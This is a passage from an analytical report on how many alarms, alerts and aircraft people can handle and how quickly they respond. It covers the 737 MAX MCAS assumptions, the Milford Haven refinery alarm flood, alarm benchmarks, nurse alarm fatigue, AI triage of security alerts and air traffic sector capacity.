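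That is a coherent way to design an aircraft, but it makes the pilot a component whose reliability matters as much as the sensor's. Suppose MCAS misfires once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew fails to control it. To limit such crashes to one in a billion hours, crews would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Demonstrating this at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Nobody runs simulator tests on that scale, so a manufacturer that counts on the pilot has to base much of its safety case on judgement.

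Boeing also withheld information about MCAS from pilots. In 2016 it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the committee, most MAX crews first learned of MCAS from a message Boeing sent to airlines 12 days after the Lion Air crash.

### Where the four seconds came from

*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body for aircraft and avionics makers, traces the four-second figure to FAA guidance for test flights. When test pilots try out a malfunction, they deliberately wait at least one second to represent recognition, then one to three seconds, depending on the phase of flight, to represent reaction, before correcting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that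 examined the MAX's certification, observed that manufacturers seemed to have turned this guidance into a design assumption that pilots will respond correctly within four seconds.

The flight test shows that the aircraft can recover if the pilot waits four seconds, but it isn't evidence that an airline pilot who doesn't know a fault is coming will react that quickly. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's recognition and reaction times, and several that contradicted them. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. The guidance called for manufacturers to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

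Boeing had its own evidence against the four-second assumption. In 2012 it used a simulator to assess a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn, a turn that becomes steadily tighter. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found an email describing the results for two test pilots. One, helped by teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer who wrote the email asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as hazardous, because trained pilots would respond quickly enough, or as catastrophic, because some would not. At least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 recorded the slow response. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about it.

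Two pilots are far too few to estimate how often crews would be late. The test also did not recreate the accidents, because airliners seldom fly such turns and a failure during one may deserve a different severity rating than in a normal climb. Still, test pilots in a simulator session about hazards had more reason to expect trouble than an airline crew does. One slow response disproved the idea that every trained pilot reacts within four seconds, and it gave Boeing a good reason to test more pilots.

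### What the simulator tests left out

To validate its hazard assessment, Boeing made the simulator's stabiliser move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have commanded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. Boeing did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to assess the pilots' response to the movement regardless of its cause. In flight, however, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off several other warnings.

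| | Simulator test | Lion Air, preceding flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic nose-down trim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference between the two sensors | Not simulated | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airspeed and altitude alerts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Graded "major" | Landed safely | Crashed after 13 minutes | Crashed after 6 minutes |

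The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, which pilots usually correct by lowering the nose. The airspeed and altitude alerts mean that the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree, and each alert has its own checklist. A pilot therefore had to decide which instruments to believe and which checklist to start while the column shook and the nose kept dropping. In its assessment, Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the *continuous* nose-down movement of a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS stopped after about ten seconds or when they trimmed, then started again five seconds later.

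The crew of the Lion Air flight before flight 610, in the same aircraft, reversed several automatic stabiliser movements before they noticed the pattern. The captain then cut the power with the cutout switches. When he restored it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser. They took much longer than four seconds to find the right procedure, but they survived because they kept reversing the MCAS movements until they found it.

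The next crew, on flight 610, also reversed the first nose-down movements. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully towards the end. Pilots who knew how MCAS worked might have kept the flaps extended.

The first automatic movement on Ethiopian 302 lasted nine seconds. The captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended, or some 12 seconds after it began, although he may have pulled on the column earlier. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required. By then it was too late for this to solve the problem by itself, because the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact,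 the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots' response. Simultaneous alerts can divide and narrow pilots' attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. On modern aircraft, one failed part may feed many systems, each of which can raise its own alarm without identifying the shared cause. Before Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, the crew likewise received a succession of failure messages that did not help them trace the failures to blocked airspeed probes.

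### Boeing's explanation and the committee's criticism

Boeing told the House committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activation during development. They decided against a redesign because they judged that crews could manage the condition with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". Notes from a June 2016 meeting add that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure, and that MCAS was small in comparison. So the engineers knew about at least some of the extra warnings but treated them as a reason to worry less about MCAS.

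Boeing's explanation has some basis. The runaway-stabiliser procedure existed, and it worked on the Lion Air flight before the first crash. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with FAA requirements. The FAA's draft review after that crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. The committee replied that the rules were at fault if an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

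The committee also criticised Boeing's engineers for dismissing warnings from colleagues. In 2015, one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had countered a test pilot's attempts to trim, another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim, which is roughly what happened at the end of flight 610.

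After that crash, the FAA ordered operators to tell crews to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the cutout switches off. The order listed nine signs that might accompany the failure but did not mention MCAS, because the FAA thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Endsley, whose work on situation awareness was discussed earlier, told the committee that the list did little to help pilots identify an MCAS failure and that the order should have required training. The FAA's reasoning makes sense for a pilot who has already recognised a runaway stabiliser, but recognising it was the difficult part.

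### How long pilots take to respond

Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed the evidence on response times for the FAA. They found little, partly because manufacturers treat their own data as proprietary. These are the main figures:

| Situation | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An alert that demands immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds | Simulator studies of one aircraft, published 1980 to 1982 |
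| An instruction from the collision-avoidance system | 5 seconds | An FAA modelling assumption |
| The same kind of instruction, after a 40-second advance warning | Under 2 seconds | A simulator study of a prototype |
| Loss of thrust in both engines after a bird strike | 35 seconds | An allowance the NTSB used in simulations |
| Unexpected behaviour by the automation | 18 seconds on average, for the 7 of 16 pilots who succeeded | A simulator study from 2015 |

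The first figure is the total time for three steps. Pilots took two to three seconds to detect the alert, five to six to decide what to do, and one to two to begin acting. The decision took most of the time, so a louder alarm can save only a second or two. Even the lower total, eight seconds, is twice the four seconds that manufacturers assumed.

The collision-avoidance system shortens the decision because it gives the pilot an instruction, such as to climb. In an early study, pilots took between one and seven seconds to respond. In the later study with the advance warning, pilots also received several instructions in the same session, so they had reason to expect another. They took longer than normal when the system reversed an instruction, for instance by ordering a climb after a descent. In data published by the Flight Safety Foundation on ground-proximity warnings, the most common response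 time was two seconds. Four seconds is therefore a reasonable allowance for some well-rehearsed responses to a clear instruction, but a poor one for a crew that first has to work out which of several problems is real.

The 35-second figure comes from the investigation of the US Airways flight that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after hitting a flock of birds. The NTSB wanted to know whether the aircraft could have reached an airport, so its simulations had to include the time the crew needed to recognise the bird strike, judge the remaining thrust and choose a course of action. The NTSB did not cite data for the figure. Because it is an allowance for a complicated decision in one accident, a designer cannot treat it as a measured average.

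In the automation study, air traffic control told the pilots to speed up and descend. The automation instead levelled the aircraft off to keep it from going too fast, which surprised nine of the 16 pilots. Seven assessed the situation correctly and reduced speed. They took 18 seconds on average, but that figure leaves out the nine who failed, so it is not the time a typical pilot needs. A time-reliability curve like those in the nuclear section would not rise above 44% here, however long the pilots had. With so few pilots, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. When the researchers added cues about the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, all the pilots responded appropriately, and faster. This suggests that better information may help more than extra time.

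Surprise can slow people down. The House committee cited a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen for the claim that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full cognitive abilities after being startled. In a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, Gillen cited other researchers who put the recovery time at up to 30 seconds. Pilots can act before they have fully recovered, so neither figure is a response time. Gillen said that in an emergency they tend to fall back on patterns they have seen before. This helps if the fault resembles one they have practised.

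Cardosi and colleagues warned against applying a response time from one task or group of pilots to another. Response times vary with training, experience, workload, fatigue and the airline's culture, and unusual events cause more errors and slower responses. They regarded simulator results as a best case. Designers can use the published figures to spot an implausible assumption, but to support a new one, they need to test pilots' responses to the actual failure with all the alerts it would cause.

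### Testing with representative pilots

Such a test also needs suitable pilots. Experts diagnose problems differently from novices, and Cardosi and colleagues concluded that professional test pilots are not the best guide to how other pilots will behave. GAMA wants the industry to define a representative group of pilots, taking into account experience, training, language, culture and body size. Existing guidance allows a manufacturer to assume a "qualified" crew but doesn't define "qualified".

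The number of pilots tested matters too. When the FAA evaluates a new aircraft to decide what training its pilots need, it usually tests only two or three crews in addition to its own pilots. Even if three crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, so the evaluators also have to rely on expert judgement.

Several FAA evaluators and human-factors specialists whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed objected to including pilots from foreign airlines in tests. The FAA doesn't control these pilots' training, so if one fails, it is hard to know why. In one study, crews whose first language was not English took longer to respond to malfunctions because they had trouble with technical words in the handbook. A more varied group does make a small test harder to interpret, but Boeing sells its aircraft all over the world, and both MAX accidents happened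 to foreign airlines. Testing more crews is better than leaving these pilots out, which would make the results look more consistent than the performance on which the safety case relies.

### What changed after the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019:

1. Require Boeing to reconsider the MAX safety assessments that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, taking account of every alert that could accompany a failure, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
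2. Require the same of manufacturers of all other American airliners.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the problem and encourage them to check their own processes.
4. Develop sound methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into regulations and guidance.
6. Develop design standards for tools that show pilots which failure or action has priority.
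7. Require such tools on airliners.

The fourth recommendation is the hardest to carry out, and others depend on it. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. More than four years after the NTSB's recommendations, Cardosi and colleagues still knew of no valid way to reliably predict what pilots would do in actual operations.

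In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to assess significant changes to existing airliners using realistic pilot response times, and to update the assessment after each further significant change. The aim is to prevent a repeat of 2016, when Boeing did not update its preliminary safety assessment to describe the expanded MCAS. The Act also requires manufacturers to use airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their evaluations, and the FAA to train its staff in human factors.

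Another provision bars the FAA from certifying an airliner unless the manufacturer has based its assumed response times on tests, analysis or other technical validation. According to the text reproduced by GAMA, the bar takes effect only after an expert review has been held and the FAA has then issued the regulations it considers necessary.

Some of these changes were in place by late 2026. Boeing had developed an MCAS update with additional layers of protection, and the FAA's evaluations had begun to include airline pilots, which the evaluators welcomed. In August 2024 the agency replaced its 1988 guidance on safety assessments with Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024). The circular implements part of the 2020 Act by emphasising that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times to them. Following it is voluntary, and manufacturers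 may propose other ways to comply with the underlying regulation. In December 2024 GAMA (2024) published an industry method for analysing human error in certification. It covers errors that a qualified crew might make, through action or inaction, in normal and abnormal conditions. It is unclear how much of the remaining programme the FAA has completed, including whether it has issued the regulations that would bring the certification bar into force.

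The new circular should at least make an assumption like Boeing's easier to challenge. A manufacturer that follows it and assumes a four-second response has to state which failure the figure applies to, and the FAA can then ask for the evidence. Good evidence will remain scarce as long as manufacturers don't share their measurements.

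## How many alarms a process-plant operator can answer

The nuclear and aircraft cases concerned how long a crew needs to deal with one fault. In a refinery or chemical plant, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms, many more than the simultaneous alerts in the 737 MAX cockpit. The operator's limit is then the number of alarms one person can answer in ten minutes. An alarm here is a sound and an on-screen message that alert the operator to something needing action, usually because a measurement has passed a set value.

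### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that stopped the crude distillation unit, and during the morning the operators shut down every unit it supplied except one, a catalytic cracker. The explosion came some five hours later. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the sequence:

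1. A valve at the outlet of a process vessel was shut, while the control system showed it as open.
2. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full.
3. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off unwanted gas.
4. The flare system could not cope with so much liquid. Some of it passed through the drum meant to catch it, and the drum's outlet pipe failed.
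5. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, found a source of ignition some 110 metres away, and exploded.

HSE's summary lists an excessive number of alarms among the causes but gives no count. The figure usually cited is 275 alarms in about the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Two operators dividing them perfectly would have had 4.8 seconds per alarm, which is long enough to silence an alarm but hardly long enough to read it and decide what it means.

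The operators' screens made this harder. One indicator gave a false reading for the valve, and the graphics had no overview of the process, which might have shown liquid entering the vessel and none leaving it. The operators had to work this out from separate readings while new alarms kept arriving.

Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. HSE also blames inadequate maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The upset began hours before those last 11 minutes, so the operators had earlier chances to stop the unit. But the count shows that by the end they could not have used the alarms to find the fault.

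### The benchmarks and their origin

The best-known limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) first published in 1999. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the values from that edition:

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | EEMUA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | Fewer than 1 | The goal |
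| Steady operation | 2 | Manageable |
| Steady operation | 5 | Probably too demanding |
| First ten minutes after an upset | Fewer than 10 | Manageable |
| First ten minutes after an upset | More than 20 | Hard to cope with |

The American standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, similarly allows one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. Honeywell's *Alarm Management Standards* describes the international standard, IEC 62682, as an adaptation of the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2, and EEMUA describes both standards as aligned with its own guide. Their agreement therefore doesn't independently confirm the numbers. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*, a rate too high for the operator to manage, and counts the flood as over when the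 rate drops below five. In the final minutes at Milford Haven, the rate was 250 alarms per ten minutes, 25 times the ten-alarm threshold.

The control-system vendor Emerson (2016) wrote in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering that the targets came largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the documents. It called for more human-factors research to validate the targets. Experience is a reasonable starting point, but it can also reflect what plants find achievable. A survey of 37 operator consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, slightly above the rate that EEMUA calls manageable. An HSE study found an average of five, and on 95% of its consoles the monthly peaks averaged 31 to 50.

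Modelling gives some support to the figure for upsets. Honeywell (2005) reports that Reising, Downs and Bayn used video recordings of simulator training to code what operators did during upsets and how often. They then ran two modelling analyses, and both suggested that ten alarms in ten minutes is a reasonable limit.

### Testing operators at different alarm rates

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned a more direct test from Louisiana State University. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) describes the first experiment. Thirty-nine students each worked through ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator, at five alarm rates and with two types of display. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20.

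Because students may not perform like professionals and a ten-minute test is short, Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms. At 30 a queue began to form, as expected, since someone who needs 26 seconds per alarm can answer only 23 in ten minutes. Even at 19 seconds each, one operator would have needed almost an hour and a half to answer Milford Haven's 275 alarms.

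David Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who both worked on the research, concluded in Chemical Processing that the EEMUA and ISA numbers are conservative. They may be right about simple alarms, but they acknowledged that the experiments gave operators no other work. In a plant, operators also adjust the process, talk to colleagues and keep records. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* warns that people can perhaps answer ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

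The benchmarks for steady operation may be so much lower than the rates these operators managed because some alarms take longer to answer. At 24 seconds each, five alarms take up only 20% of a ten-minute period. But if the operator has to check a trend and radio a colleague to look at a pump, each alarm might take four minutes, and five would be twice as much work as one person can do in that period.

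### From an alarm count to utilisation

An engineer can estimate whether a particular operator will keep up in four steps:

1. Count the alarms at each console in every ten-minute period.
2. Measure the handling time, from when the operator turns to an alarm until the response is complete. Leave out time the alarm spends waiting, or the queue will inflate the estimate of the work.
3. Multiply the two, add the operator's other work, and divide by the time in the period. The result is utilisation.
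4. Repeat the calculation for the busiest periods.

Suppose a console receives 130 alarms in a day, 80 of them during one 20-minute upset. Each alarm takes 24 seconds to handle, which is within the range Buddaraju measured, and other duties take up 30% of the operator's time, including during the upset.

| | Whole day | The 20-minute upset |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 130 | 80 |
| Average per ten minutes | 0.9 | 40 |
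| Alarm work | 52 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Utilisation, alarms only | 4% | 160% |
| Utilisation with other duties | 34% | 190% |

The daily average meets EEMUA's goal of fewer than one alarm per ten minutes, so a manager who saw only that number would miss the overload during the upset. The operator can answer only 35 of the 80 alarms before the upset ends, and needs another 26 minutes to clear the rest. If the operator takes alarms in order of arrival, one that sounds just four minutes into the upset waits more than five minutes. Even if the operator drops all other duties, 30 alarms are still unanswered when the upset ends.

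Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators faced at least three or four hundred alarms a day. Investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift after an incident, or about 12 a minute.

Alarm floods especially weaken a safety case that relies on an operator answering one specific alarm. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains that companies often count such alarms as reducing the risk of a major accident, and that these "highly managed alarms" require more documentation than others. But the fault that triggers one of these alarms may also trigger 79 others. An analyst who times the operator's response when the plant is quiet will underestimate the time needed during a flood, because most of that time may pass before the operator gets to the alarm.

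### Reducing the load, and what can go wrong

The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that need no action. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Engineers review each alarm and delete those that fail this test, which is called *rationalisation*. However, a signal that needs no response in normal operation may be the first sign of an unusual fault. Engineers can reduce the risk of missing it by keeping the measurement on a display or in a log.

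The remaining alarms need priorities. EEMUA and ISA suggest making about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. In the worked example, that gives 4 high, 12 medium and 64 low. The 16 high- and medium-priority alarms take 6.4 minutes to handle, so the operator can answer all of them during the upset even with the other duties. The professionals in the Louisiana experiment similarly spent less time on low-priority alarms so that they could keep up with the rest. Prioritising works well if the labels are right. If an engineer has marked the alarm that matters as low priority, the operator will get to it after the high- and medium-priority alarms, which is later than if there were no priorities.

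Displays can also group alarms by priority, which significantly shortened response times in the student experiment. Professionals were slightly faster on average with the grouped display, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, 80% of them preferred it. The professionals saw far fewer high-priority alarms than the students, so grouping may help mainly when many urgent alarms arrive together. Another kind of grouping combines several alarms from one machine into a single message, such as "compressor fault". This shortens the list, but operators may miss a second, more serious fault in the same compressor because the message is already on the screen.

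Suppression by plant state silences alarms that are to be expected, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has switched off. This could help a great deal in an upset like Milford Haven's, where the operators had shut down most of the units. But it works only if the control system has the plant's state right, and at Milford Haven the system wrongly showed a crucial outlet valve as open. A rule that silenced a warning whenever that valve appeared to be open would have hidden the problem.

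Norwegian design principles distributed by the research institute SINTEF define a filtered alarm as one that the operator cannot find anywhere in the system. They also call for a set of *key alarms*, including all the important safety-related ones, that stay visible and usable during an overload. A plant that suppresses alarms aggressively needs such a set because nobody can foresee every way a suppression rule will fail.

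### What false alarms do to later responses

A false alarm takes up the operator's time, and it may also slow the response to the next real one, because people learn that alarms usually mean nothing. Researchers have studied this more in hospitals than in most other workplaces. According to the 2020 review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, as many as 85% to 99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant, and responding to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time. If these alarms take as long to answer as real ones, they fill roughly a third of the nurse's shift.

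*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Bonafide and colleagues at a children's hospital as evidence that frequent false alarms measurably slow the response to real events. But nurses may respond more slowly because they distrust the monitor or because they are still dealing with the previous alarm, and comparing quiet and noisy shifts cannot easily separate the two causes. The distinction matters because hiring more nurses would shorten the queue of alarms but would not make nurses trust the monitor more.

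Nurses fail to respond properly to many alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) classed a response as ineffective if a nurse silenced the alarm, ignored it, answered late, or turned it off without investigating. The share of ineffective responses fell from 61% to 53% after the nurses received a manual on managing alarms, so the manual apparently helped. The study does not show how many of the alarms that got an ineffective response were false.

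Better filtering at the source may achieve more. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from monitors tracking babies' pulse and blood oxygen in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. If the monitors waited just over 30 seconds before sounding, nurses would hear only about one in eight of these alarms. They would also learn of every real emergency half a minute later, so doctors would first have to establish that a newborn can safely wait that long.

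### Whether AI triage saves work

Security operations centres, whose analysts watch computer networks for attacks, have a similar problem. Conklin and colleagues cite figures from the security vendor Vectra AI showing that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and report that 83% are false positives. That leaves about 3,000 alerts a day unexamined, and about 500 of those would be genuine if analysts chose which alerts to examine at random. Analysts presumably choose better than that, but companies want an AI system to sort the alerts first because there are so many. Such a system could miss some attacks and still do better than an overloaded team.

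Whether an AI system reduces the analysts' work depends on how much of its output they have to check. Suppose 1,000 alerts need five minutes each, or 5,000 minutes in total. The system closes 800 and passes 200 to the analysts, and reading its explanations adds a minute to each alert.

| What analysts check | Minutes of work |
|---|---|
| Every alert, without AI | 5,000 |
| The 200 alerts passed on, plus a random 80 of the closed ones at five minutes each | 1,600 |
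| The 200 passed on, plus one minute on each closed alert | 2,000 |
| Every alert in full, plus the AI system's explanation | 6,000 |

The last arrangement is the most cautious and takes 20% more work than having no AI. The third allows one minute for an alert that used to need five minutes of investigation, which is probably too short for a real check. Analysts under pressure may approve whatever the system has decided, a risk that also arises with approval requests from AI agents. Random checks save the most work but can easily miss rare errors. If five of the 800 closed alerts were real attacks, a random sample of 80 would have a 59% chance of containing none of them.

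Research from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to assume a large saving. Conklin and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues (2025) of analysts using language models in a working security centre. The analysts used the models to gather context and make sense of alerts, but rarely to reach a final verdict. Singh and colleagues advised that such tools present evidence instead of recommendations. This may well improve analysts' decisions, but the analysts would still have to decide on every alert themselves.

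Conklin and colleagues propose to go further for a submarine technician who watches a network of nearly a thousand devices. Their system would estimate how busy the technician is from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. When the technician is busy, the AI would handle more low-value alerts itself. When outside connections make a cyberattack more likely, it would pass more alerts to the technician. The researchers recognise that this could teach the technician to approve the AI's decisions without thinking, so they require regular reviews by a person and a log of everything the system hides. They present their central claim, that such data can predict how well a person reviews alerts, as a hypothesis, and they have not yet tested the design on operators.

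In their opinion article *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) object on practical grounds that when an automated system flags a possible failure, someone with the right expertise still has to judge it. This is true, but triage that closes most alerts correctly can still be worth using. A team that wants to rely on such triage should measure the analysts' total time, including the time they spend checking the AI, and count the attacks it closed by mistake. Showing fewer alerts on the screen is not enough, because an AI system can do that by hiding alerts that analysts needed to see.

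## How many aircraft an air traffic controller can handle

Plant operators have to deal with alarms as they come, but air traffic managers can hold back some of a controller's work. During the long middle part of a flight, one controller or a small team keeps aircraft apart within a block of airspace called a *sector*. When forecasts show too many aircraft heading for a sector, managers can keep some of them on the ground or send them around it. They therefore need to know in advance how many aircraft a sector's controllers can handle.

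EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, defines a sector's capacity as the number of flights controllers can handle in a given time without overload or a loss of safety. Planners express it as the number of aircraft entering per hour or the number in the sector at once. Controllers' time usually limits capacity before physical space does.

### What happens when a forecast exceeds the limit

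The FAA's figure for each sector is the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP), a count of aircraft in the sector at once. Software predicts each sector's traffic minute by minute and raises an alert for any 15-minute interval in which demand exceeds the MAP (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*, 2014). Under the current rules (FAA, *Monitor Alert Parameter*), traffic managers look at least an hour ahead, and preferably between 90 minutes and two and a half hours. The 2014 edition (FAA, *Facility Operation and Administration*) advised them to act about an hour before an overload, and mainly on overloads that would last more than about five minutes.

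Managers typically respond to an alert by accepting a short overload, assigning another controller or splitting the sector in two, according to *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)* by Hanson, Gulding and Afshar. If that isn't enough, they can space aircraft further apart, delay departures, reroute flights or hold them in the air.

Splitting a sector can add a lot of capacity, though it doesn't make any controller work faster. In January 2025 the FAA divided a sector over the Gulf, limited to 21 aircraft, into a lower sector limited to 20 and an upper one limited to 21. The total nearly doubles only if traffic spreads evenly between the two, and every aircraft that climbs across the boundary needs a handover.

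### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

The FAA introduced its original method of calculating the MAP in 1995. The FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, a presentation to other countries' air traffic authorities, derives it from the assumption that a sector works best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes is 900 seconds, which leaves 36 seconds of the controller's time for each aircraft. The formula is

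N = 60T / 36

where N is the number of aircraft in the sector at once and T is the average time, in minutes, that an aircraft spends there. An aircraft that stays longer spreads its 36 seconds of work over more minutes, so the controller can have more of them at once. The FAA capped the result at 18. Facilities could adjust it by up to three aircraft in either direction, or further if the traffic managers and the controllers' representatives agreed.

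Asked where the 36 seconds came from, Vern Payne, who answered questions for the FAA at a workshop recorded in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), said that observers had sat behind controllers with stopwatches. (ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency.)

Hanson and colleagues applied the formula to real sectors run by the Miami control centre. In one week of October 2015, flights spent an average of 6.34 minutes, or 380 seconds, in sector 46. Dividing by 36 gives a limit of 10.6 aircraft.

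This limit leaves the controller no spare time. If 10.6 aircraft are always present and each stays 6.34 minutes, 100 aircraft pass through in an hour. At 36 seconds of work per aircraft, they occupy the controller for the full hour. The cap of 18 leaves some spare time in large sectors. If aircraft stay for 20 minutes, 18 at once means 54 an hour, which occupies the controller for 54% of the time.

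### Why counting aircraft is not enough

Miami had published a limit of 15 aircraft for sector 46 instead of using the calculated limit. For sector 3, where flights stayed 15.5 minutes on average, the formula gave a limit of almost 26, which the cap reduced to 18, but the centre allowed only 10.

| Miami sector | Average stay | Calculated MAP | Published MAP | Controller time per aircraft at the published MAP, if fully busy |
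|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 6.3 minutes | 10.6 | 15 | 25 seconds |
| 3 | 15.5 minutes | 18 | 10 | 93 seconds |

The last column works backward from each published limit to the work per aircraft it implies. An aircraft in sector 3 apparently needed more than three times as much attention as one in sector 46. Flights through sector 3 varied widely in length, while those through sector 46 were much alike. Hanson and colleagues inferred that Miami's staff had corrected the formula from experience, although they had no record of the reasons. A sector's calculated limit could also change by as much as 4.6 aircraft, depending on which of seven autumn weeks the analysts chose.

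Two aircraft that cruise along the same route at the same speed may need little more than a greeting and a handover. If their routes cross and one is climbing, the controller has to predict whether they will come too close, choose which one to move, give the instruction, check that the pilot repeats it correctly and watch the result. The number of possible pairs also rises faster than the number of aircraft, from 45 pairs with 10 aircraft to 105 with 15, though most pairs never come near each other. Weather can add to the work. Welch (2007) distinguishes storms that reduce the usable airspace from those that make the remaining traffic harder to control. Coordinating with neighbouring sectors also takes time, even before an aircraft arrives.

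For such reasons the FAA abandoned the flight-time table. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) announced a workload-based replacement, developed with the research organisation MITRE, and explained that the old method ignored the complexity of each sector's traffic and did not cover combined sectors. The new model works roughly as follows:

1. Analysts list the controller's tasks, such as accepting an aircraft, changing its altitude or keeping it clear of another, and estimate how long each takes.
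2. They add up the task times over rolling 15-minute periods and set a threshold at 90% of the time, or 810 of 900 seconds.
3. They sort the traffic into types, such as cruising or climbing, with much or little work to keep aircraft apart, and give each type a limit based on the highest traffic observed.
4. They average these limits, weighted by how often each type occurs, and experts adjust the result.

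In the FAA's example, the limit is 22 aircraft for cruising traffic with few conflicts, which occurs 32% of the time, and 19 for climbing and descending traffic with few conflicts, which occurs 41% of the time. The rarest and hardest traffic mixes have a limit of 17. The weighted average is 20.

An average limit can be too high for the conditions at a given moment. In this example, the sector spends 54.5% of its time in conditions where the limit should be below 20, usually 19 but occasionally 17. The rules therefore let managers adjust the MAP during the day, for instance when there are thunderstorms. Limits based on the highest observed traffic have another weakness, because handling that many aircraft once does not show that controllers could do so reliably.

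### Seventy per cent or ninety

Eurocontrol simulates the controller's tasks instead. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* describes a program that runs a day's traffic through a model of the airspace. Each event in a flight triggers tasks of known length. When an aircraft enters, the controller answers the first call, updates the flight data and searches for conflicts. A descent adds a clearance and a check that the aircraft has reached the new level. The program adds up the task times, fits a curve relating them to the number of aircraft entering per hour, and uses the curve to find the number at which the controller is busy for 42 minutes in the hour.

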